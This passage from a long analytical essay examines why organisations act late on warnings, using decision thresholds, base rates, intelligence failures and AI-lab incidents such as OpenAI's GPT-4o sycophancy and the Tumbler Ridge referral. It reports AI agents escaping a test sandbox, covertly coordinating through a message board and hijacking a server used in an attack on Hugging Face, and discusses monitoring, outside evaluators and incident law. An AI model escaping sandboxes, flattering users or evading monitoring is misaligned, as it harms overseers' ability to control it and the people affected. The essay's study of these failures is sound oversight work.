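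OpenAI changed its process afterwards. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The commitment on blocking launches is the most relevant here, but someone still has to decide how strong a tester's concerns must be to block one.

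### Telling a routine fault from a warning

Most anomalies are minor, and an organisation that treated each one as a possible disaster would get little done. Barkett and colleagues explain that this is why operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, handled routine anomalies informally. Patching a problem before understanding it is often right too, as long as people keep investigating afterwards. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on that Sunday night, it did not fully understand why the model flattered people, but waiting for an explanation would have prolonged the harm.

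A fault is more likely to be routine if engineers can reproduce it, explain it and predict when it will return. The Therac-25's manufacturer could do none of these when it announced its 100,000-fold improvement in safety. If a fault returns after a repair, especially by a different route, this suggests that the repair blocked one path without removing the cause.

Assessors should also ask what prevented the harm. If a sandbox stops an agent from escaping, a safeguard has worked, but if the agent escapes and happens to find nothing of interest, the company was lucky, and the next escape may cause harm. Success under different conditions can be similarly misleading. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX airliner had already been proven in a military tanker, but the airliner's version had key differences that the company did not explain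 to pilots. Fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019.

The size of a fault can matter less than which assumption it disproves. High-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with few accidents, treat even small irregularities as needing attention. According to The Decoder, OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the usual safeguards because it expected the models to stay inside the sandbox. An escape that harmed nobody still removed that justification, and OpenAI then needed either new safeguards or a new argument for going without them.

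## How sure one must be before acting

Even an assessor who reads a warning correctly will rarely be certain. Someone then has to decide whether, for example, a 15% chance of danger is enough to stop an expensive test. Decision theory has a simple rule for this, which shows how people can respond late even when they are open-minded and read the evidence correctly.

### The threshold

Suppose that stopping causes a loss S whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss L if it is. If the danger is real with probability p, carrying on has an expected loss of pL, so stopping is the better choice when p is greater than S/L. The probability must be above 1% if L is 100 times S, and above 20% if L is five times S.

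This assumes that stopping always works. If it would prevent the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles.

The manager also needs to know how likely danger is once an alarm has sounded. This probability is often much lower than the quality of the alarm suggests. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 test runs, of which 10, or 1%, are dangerous. Its alarm catches 90% of the dangerous runs but also sounds in 5% of the safe ones. On average it will sound in 9 dangerous runs and 49.5 safe ones, so the chance that an alarm means danger is 9 in 58.5, or about 15%. The share of all runs that are dangerous, here 1%, is called the base rate. People who forget it tend to guess closer to 90%.

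With S set at 1, the average costs of three policies are:

| Policy | Total cost if L = 100 | Total cost if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 1,000 | 50 |
| Stop on every alarm | 158.5 | 63.5 |
| Cancel every run | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When L is 100, stopping on every alarm leads to a total loss of about 158, with 58.5 from the stops and 100 from the one dangerous run that the alarm misses. That is far better than never stopping, even though about 85% of the stops are unnecessary. A boss who judged the manager by the share of needless stops would probably tell them to stop less often. When L is 5, the threshold rises to 20%, and stopping on an alarm is no longer worthwhile.

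A cheaper way of stopping lowers the probability of danger at which acting is worthwhile. Suppose the company can pause a run for a tenth of the cost of cancelling it, for long enough to find out whether the danger is real. Even with L at 5, pausing is then worthwhile at any probability above 2.5%, counting the cost of cancelling the runs that prove dangerous.

### Waiting without being irrational

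Two managers can agree on how accurate the alarm is and still disagree about whether to stop. If one thinks only 1 run in 2,000 is dangerous, an alarm raises that manager's estimate of the danger to 0.9%, just below the 1% threshold for L = 100, so this manager lets the run continue.

The manager may be badly wrong about the base rate and not yet be able to tell. New systems have short records, which are as weak evidence as the space shuttle's early successes were, so people must estimate the base rate partly from older systems or intuition. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on 27 June may have assumed a low base rate.

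A company may also ignore losses that fall on others. Suppose a dangerous run would do 100 units of harm, 5 of them to the company itself, and stopping the run would cost the company 1 unit. If the company counts everyone's losses, it should stop once the chance of harm reaches 1%. If it counts only its own, it should wait for 20%, so the 15% alarm isn't enough. This can happen even when everyone in the company judges the danger correctly. More evidence could still get the company to act, but it would have to be much stronger than the public would want, and stronger evidence usually comes later. Stopping can also mean falling behind competitors, which raises the company's threshold further.

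These two causes need different remedies. Data from other companies might correct a mistaken base rate. A company that ignores other people's losses needs a reason to count them, such as legal liability.

### Probability without severity

Many warnings give decision-makers only a judgement of probability, such as "low". This is not enough, because under the formula a low probability can be above the threshold if the loss is large enough.

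Barnea thinks that Israeli officers made this mistake in the early hours of 7 October 2023, before Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. They judged an attack unlikely, probably because they believed Hamas was deterred. Barnea argues that they should also have asked what would happen if they were wrong, and therefore raised the alert at dawn and sent more troops. He recommends a matrix that plots probability against impact, so that an unlikely but severe attack gets separate attention.

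He also mentions the view that the officers underestimated the impact too, because they underrated Hamas and overrated their own defences. If so, the matrix would not have helped much, since they would have given low scores on both axes.

Barnea's advice is also hard to apply on an ordinary night, because an attack on a hostile border is always possible and would always be severe. An army that considered only severity would be on alert permanently. His argument works best for minor precautions. Waking commanders and moving some units at dawn is much less disruptive than calling up the reserves, and would have been worth doing at a much lower probability of attack.

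For AI systems, the average loss from a dangerous run can be much larger than the typical loss. Suppose 95% of dangerous runs cause a loss of 5 units and the other 5% cause a loss of 2,000, for an average of about 105. Suppose also that acting on a warning loses 1 unit. A manager who has seen a few dangerous runs has probably seen only the smaller loss, and may wait until the probability of danger reaches 20% when the threshold should be about 1%.

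### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

The formula treats each alarm as a separate decision. But if needless stops lead people to ignore later alarms, each false alarm does harm that the formula leaves out.

The best-known evidence of this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, roughly three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect of false alarms was about as large as that of longer notice, so forecasters could not expect to save lives simply by warning more readily or less readily.

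Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether people took shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways they did not account for. Surveys of whether people respond to warnings have given mixed results. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although their impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the real figures. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, in which neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

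A laboratory experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) may help to reconcile these findings. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program that was sometimes wrong. They made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. They followed the advice more and decided better when the forecast included a probability.

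Very frequent false alarms therefore probably make people less responsive to warnings, but the effect seems too weak or variable to justify suppressing warnings as a general rule. It may be stronger for on-call engineers, who can get more alerts in a week than a household gets tornado warnings in years, but none of these studies tested that.

In the earlier example, suppose the company could replace its alarm with a stricter one that catches only 70% of dangerous runs but sounds in just 1% of safe ones. With L at 100, the stricter alarm leads to a total loss of about 317, twice that of the sensitive one. But if staff grew tired of the sensitive alarm and acted on only half of its warnings, its total loss would rise to about 579. The stricter alarm is the better choice once staff heed fewer than about four in five of the sensitive alarm's warnings. A company can find out whether its staff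 heed enough warnings by counting how many alerts they close without looking into them.

### Betts on why some failures are inevitable

Betts drew a pessimistic conclusion from trade-offs like this one. *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* argues mainly that each remedy for one kind of failure makes another kind more likely. An agency that assumes the worst will miss fewer attacks, but it will spend a lot on needless preparations, may provoke the enemy it fears, and will send so many warnings that leaders stop listening. If leaders hear from more analysts with different views, they may just pick the view they already liked. Sharing secrets widely helps people combine related information but makes leaks more likely.

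Betts thought reforms could improve intelligence a little and were worth making. But he also thought governments needed some "tolerance for disaster", meaning they should assume in their planning that some warnings will fail.

The arithmetic supports a modest version of Betts's argument. An alarm that catches 90% of dangerous runs has a 65% chance of missing at least one dangerous run out of ten. Some failure is therefore likely over the years even if everyone does their job, but any particular failure may still have been avoidable. People who have just ignored a clear warning could easily misuse the argument as an excuse.

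One reply to Betts is that better information can reduce misses and false alarms together. Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) compares Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers worked out the target and the date and the navy was waiting for the Japanese fleet. The comparison is not quite fair, because by then the two countries were at war and nobody needed persuading that Japan might attack. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl compared failures with attacks that governments had prevented, and concluded that warnings succeed when they are specific and the leaders who get them are receptive. General warnings that something bad is coming rarely lead to action, even when they are correct.

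Barnea replies that Israel, at least, has hardly tried to reform. After the 1973 war an official commission recommended an independent intelligence adviser to the prime minister, and in 2004 a parliamentary committee proposed an intelligence unit in the prime minister's office. By his account, governments acted on neither. He contrasts this with the dozens of reforms in the United States since 1947. But the United States was also surprised on 11 September 2001 and wrong about Iraq's weapons, so its record does little to refute Betts.

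Gat goes further than Betts: he thinks Israel can't rely on warnings and should keep a larger standing army, so that a surprise attack would do less damage. In terms of the formula, he wants to reduce L because he doubts that anyone can estimate p. Barnea objects that such an army would take money from the economy and from civilian welfare. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, had chosen a small standing army with large reserves for the same reason. An AI company faces a similar choice between spending money on reading alerts and spending it on a sandbox that contains the model even if nobody reads them.

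### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In June 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to report a user to the police, knowing that a false alarm could also hurt someone. Its automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account whose user described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI closed the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

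The main official source is a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers examined the user's account to decide whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. O'Leary wrote that, based on what they could see, the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the full standard was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

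This standard requires the possible harm to be serious but takes no account of how serious it is. A threatened massacre therefore has to be as credible and as imminent as a threatened beating, although S/L would set a much lower threshold for the massacre. Requiring imminence also tends to exclude early warnings, which leave the most time to act. The attack came eight months later, so even a reviewer who had been sure it would happen could not have called it imminent in June. The requirement has some basis, because plans change and most people who write about violence never commit any.

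People disagree about how credible the threat looked. *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the user later told ChatGPT, from a second account, that she had been banned after naming a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but that the scenario had not been real. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI. They allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, the executive the investigators report to, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. The Journal's reporting supports the claim that staff disagreed, but it doesn't show who made the final decision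 or why.

OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the lawsuits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The second point is little help in assessing the decision in June, because someone can be dangerous long before choosing a target and because the decision has to be judged on the messages OpenAI had by then.

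OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that a needless police visit causes a young person and their family. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a later Journal report about a meeting in the summer of 2025, where staff went through about ten cases to settle the criteria for reporting users. Investigators wanted to report far more people than the usual 15 to 30 a year, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but it did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played one in detail and uploaded a map of his school and a picture of himself with a gun.

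The Texas teenager has committed no violence that OpenAI's employees know of, but outcomes alone don't show whether the company was right about him, or whether it was wrong in June about the user who later killed people in Tumbler Ridge. Based on the published descriptions, the Texas case looks at least as alarming. Anyone who thinks OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge user on the evidence it had should probably think it should have reported the teenager too.

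A referral also does less harm than the police action that may follow it, because the police can check what they already know before doing anything. Local police had visited the Tumbler Ridge user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this. Her messages might have looked much more serious to someone who did, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for passing on a warning than for acting on one. However, the police already knew of some danger and had not been able to prevent the attack, so a referral might not have prevented it either.

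### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026 that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago". A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to police, and under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account. OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date of the change, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If it loosened the criteria before 10 February, it already had a closed case that met the new standard, and apparently nobody reopened it. The minister later asked OpenAI to review cases it had flagged in the past, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). An organisation that lowers its threshold should review its past cases without being asked.

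O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds, and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. In April Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", DW reported. The same month, OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) but said that reviewers would apply them flexibly.

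The number of referrals suggests the change was large. OpenAI says it made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about 800 a year, more than 25 times the earlier figure. The two figures may not measure the same things, since the first came from unnamed employees and OpenAI gave no breakdown of the second.

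More referrals will include more mistakes. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had flagged parents who photographed their own children in the bath. OpenAI has not said how many of its 200 referrals led the police to a real danger, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the lower threshold is an improvement.

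More evidence about the original decision may soon be public. On 3 December a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the user's chat logs sealed, allowing only narrow redactions. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that largely unredacted versions of the complaints are due on 8 December. The logs should show what the reviewers could have read in June 2025. To judge whether their threshold was sensible, investigators would also need the other cases OpenAI decided not to report that year.

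## Deadlines, competition and reporting lines

A low threshold for action only helps if the warning reaches the person who decides whether to act. In most companies a warning passes through several other people first, and each may have a reason to soften or withhold it.

### Bad news on its way up

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken's *Organizational Silence* (2000), the best-known explanation of why employees keep problems from their superiors, attributes the silence mostly to managers. In this account, many managers dislike criticism and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore centralise decisions and leave staff few ways to object, and staff conclude that speaking up is risky or pointless.

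In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Of these, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker, but about a quarter thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample is too small to give a rate for workplaces in general, and the 85% would include anyone who had felt this way only once. The reasons are more useful, because a promise of protection may help people who are afraid but does little for those who expect to be ignored. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring did speak up, but their colleagues could easily have concluded from the reply that raising concerns was pointless.

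James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in 2011 that many employees follow unspoken rules about speaking up, such as never going over the boss's head and never raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The rule about data is especially harmful to early warnings, because solid data may not be available until it is too late to act.

Managers who receive a report have to decide whether to pass it on. They can't pass on everything, so some filtering is useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 test runs, an alarm sounds in 9 dangerous runs and 49.5 safe ones. Suppose each warning has to pass three managers, and each manager forwards 90% of the real warnings and half of the false ones. The executive then gets about 13 warnings, half of them real, instead of 58 that are mostly false. But about 2.4 of the 9 real warnings never reach the executive. If each dangerous run does 100 times as much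 harm as a stop, the filtering avoids about 46 stops but adds harm equal to 244 stops.

The managers in this example are honest and fairly good judges. Real managers may also hold back a warning because it reflects badly on their own project. The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Filtering may explain only part of this gap, since managers could also have started from the figure the shuttle programme needed.

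### What security staff and researchers each know

A warning can also fail to pass between departments. In an AI company, security staff watch servers and passwords, while researchers watch training runs and models. An escaping agent leaves traces in both areas. Security staff can revoke a stolen password, but usually only researchers can restore an earlier version of a model.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, suspects that OpenAI used only the first kind of remedy in July. After repairing the server, the company may have kept training the same model instead of reverting to a version that had not yet learned to use the message board. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. He relied on an inference by Mowshowitz, said he had no inside knowledge, and asked OpenAI to explain what it had done.

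The leaders of OpenAI's July response did not know what the on-call staff had found in June. A critic quoted in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) overlooks this in saying that the security team "very clearly knew" that agents were exploiting the server but failed to add monitoring. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response. This should speed up assessment because one group would see the evidence from both sides, but that group will still depend on other teams to report what they notice.

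### A certain delay against a possible accident

The person who decides whether to delay a release also has personal interests at stake. A delay is certain, visible to everyone within days, and attributed to that person, whereas an accident may never happen, or may happen after they have changed jobs, and many people would share the blame. If they stop a dangerous test, nobody sees the accident they prevented, and they may look foolish. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* attributes institutions' neglect of evidence partly to the fear of seeming alarmist by acting before danger is certain.

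Suppose a delay does the company 1 unit of harm and an accident does it 100, while a delay does the manager's career 1 unit of harm and an accident only 4. Stopping is in the company's interest whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%, but in the manager's interest only when it is above 25%. If an alarm means a 15% chance of an accident, a self-interested manager will let the test run, against the company's interest. Even directors who care only about the company therefore have a reason to give the decision to someone without a release date to meet, or to promise that nobody will be penalized for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

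Deadlines also affect how much people notice. The Decoder reports that four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters the company often runs several evaluations at once, on a separate system that it does not monitor by default. Running fewer at a time would give staff more time to read the results but delay the models.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and saying it was only one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Even if that is true, the other labs could be rushing too, so the reply doesn't answer the charge about speed. The best public evidence of schedule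 pressure is still the executives' reply to the two employees, which gave the release schedule as a reason. Nothing published shows that a deadline affected the on-call advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July.

### Two labs with private warnings

Release dates are tight partly because competitors are also planning releases. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines how competition affects what labs do with a warning. In the model, two AI labs each have an early warning system that the other cannot see. Each lab decides whether to carry out a safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. The project reduces the danger, but a lab that undertakes it may fall behind in the race.

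Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose the project costs a lab 1 unit and prevents a disaster that would cost that lab 20. If only one lab does the project, it also loses 4 units of market position to the other. The labs' models are so alike that a danger in one is a danger in both. With a 15% chance of disaster, a lab can expect these results:

| | The rival does the project | The rival carries on |
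|---|---|---|
| **The lab does the project** | −1 | −5 |
| **The lab carries on** | +1 | −3 |

Each lab is 2 units better off carrying on, whatever its rival does. Both therefore carry on and lose 3 units each, although they would lose only 1 each if both did the project. A lab deciding alone should do the project only when the chance of disaster is above 25%. An agreement binding both labs would lower that threshold to 5%, because neither would lose its position.

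The model's first main result is a similar trap, in which labs that fear losing their position set their thresholds for action so high that even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In the invented example, two labs at 15% would keep to a binding agreement if they had already made one, but would go on racing if they were already racing.

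A lab with a warning could share it and propose a joint pause, but a rival may doubt the warning because a pause might suit the lab for other reasons, for example if its next model is late anyway. Suppose the rival thinks that the lab gets a real warning in 10% of quarters and always shares it, but that in 30% of the remaining quarters it would present weak evidence as a real warning. The chance that a shared warning is real is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. If a real warning means a 15% chance of disaster, the rival puts the chance of disaster at only about 4%, so it could reasonably refuse even a binding agreement when the warning is true.

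The second main result is that a lab can make this worse by choosing which evidence to disclose. If it shows only the most alarming evidence, the rival may lose trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. In the example, if the chance of exaggeration fell from 30% to 5% because the rival could check, the rival would raise its estimate of the danger to about 10%, enough for a joint pause.

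These results depend on the assumptions that the labs' warnings are private, that safety work makes a lab lose ground, and that each lab suspects the other might exaggerate. A trusted outsider who could inspect both labs' evidence would weaken the second result but not the first, since the labs would still fear falling behind. The first result would weaken if safety work also made an AI system more useful or easier to sell. The model also treats each lab as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the filtering inside companies.

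Competitors may keep racing even when they fully understand the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both know how the risk of disaster grows with their technology. If neither firm has much trust that the other is rational, they race until disaster comes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better information about whether a rival has stopped can do harm at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, but it helps once the news travels fast enough. Making evidence of danger easier to check, as the ICML paper recommends, may therefore need to be combined with quick ways to check that a rival has paused.

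A larger danger does not necessarily make the players more careful either. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would harm both players whichever of them caused it, and its size does not affect whether a player waits or deploys. Well-designed legal liability does deter players from deploying in that model, because it changes what each stands to lose by doing so.

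Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing labs would get through "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months. A rule limiting the share of resources that every lab puts into research would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab slowed down, the delay would be much smaller, because the others would still gain as much as before from speeding up. The calibration is illustrative, so the comparison is more informative than the exact number of months.

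*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, warnings will meet the most resistance at the lab that is behind. But companies may behave differently because, unlike the participants, they have safety staff, lawyers and regulators to answer to.

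### Protected channels and a line to the board

Some causes of delay inside companies have direct legal remedies. California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to a superior, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections should help employees who fear retaliation report sooner.

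The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must tell anyone who has made a report what they have done about it, which may make reporting feel less pointless. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This lets a warning bypass managers who might filter it and reach someone who can decide sooner. But if someone had used such a channel on 26 May to report the agents' message board, the directors might not have heard until late August, more than a month after the shutdown. The quarterly rule is a minimum, and a company could send urgent reports to its board the same day.

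The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 has large gaps. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear who this includes, and that contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, are not covered. A catastrophic danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fine for retaliation is up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue.

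LawAI's most relevant criticism is that the law does not protect someone who only warns that a critical safety incident might happen. The team that saw agents leaving each other notes in May would have struggled to show that 50 lives were at stake. They may not have needed protection, since few people fear dismissal for telling a manager about odd server traffic. The law does protect any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, including a false statement by the company about its safety practices.

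### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Governments have also begun to set deadlines for telling them about incidents:

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
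| European Union, AI Act | Since August 2025 for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds firmer deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. An Illinois law similar to California's takes effect in January 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

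The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline could matter. OpenAI opened a security incident over its hijacked server on the evening of 5 July. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline, if it had been in force, would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the breach.

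The incident probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, though. Three of the law's four definitions require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about agents that had secretly taken over a server. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, quotes congressman Suhas Subramanyam as saying that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary". He overlooks SB 53, but he is largely right about incidents outside its definitions.

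A deadline mainly speeds up the report to the government. It may also speed up the company's own assessment, because someone has to decide whether an event qualifies as an incident. But if the deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident, the company has a reason not to look too closely. New York reduces this incentive by counting from when a company has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains. New York and California also let anyone report a suspected incident to the state.

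A duty to report after an incident does not require anyone to act on an earlier warning. After ignoring the message board in May, OpenAI could still have met every reporting deadline in July. Even a prompt report might not have stopped the agents. According to LawAI, the California office that receives the reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

SB 53 comes closest to such an obligation by requiring each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a company promised in its framework to stop any test in which an agent escaped, and then let one continue, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But companies write their own frameworks and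 can keep their promises vague.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules while the technology is changing too fast to write good ones. They add that California must still ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. These recommendations are not yet law.

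### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can notice warning signs that employees no longer see, and a schedule or a boss's preference should affect their assessment less. They need extensive access to find the cause of an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR wants outsiders to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let the outside researchers into its offices for only a few days.

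Anthropic has pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and in September Sam Altman responded by pledging the same for OpenAI. The agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November are more limited, as Mowshowitz describes them:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
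| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run, with a wider study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

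Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

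These terms are fairly good for a published assessment but less suited to catching a warning in time. OpenAI's evaluators can't read its internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. In July, some staff knew the important fact and the leaders didn't. An evaluator who could read both groups' messages might have noticed this before the tests restarted. The employee-level access that Anthropic and Altman pledged would be more likely to allow this. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

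Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He does not say whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from sharing information with outsiders. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" while watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's pledge.

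## Devil's advocates and genuine dissenters

When nobody in a meeting will speak against a plan, the person in charge can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whatever they believe. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. Janis recommended appointing an advocate to protect against groupthink. Later experiments suggest that an advocate is better than no criticism but a poor substitute for a colleague who really disagrees.

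The role of devil's advocate began in the Catholic Church. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reports that Pope Sixtus V created an office in the late sixteenth century whose holder had to document every possible argument against making a candidate a saint.

### How the procedure works

A workable devil's advocate process starts with a written plan that lists its assumptions. The decision-maker, or preferably someone above them, appoints an advocate who did not help to write the plan. The advocate should see the evidence behind the plan as well as the summary, because a summary may leave out evidence that didn't fit. The advocate writes down the objections and presents them before the decision-maker announces a preference. A copy goes to someone senior who has no stake in the plan. The decision-maker answers each objection in writing, by changing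 the plan, ordering a check or explaining why the objection doesn't matter.

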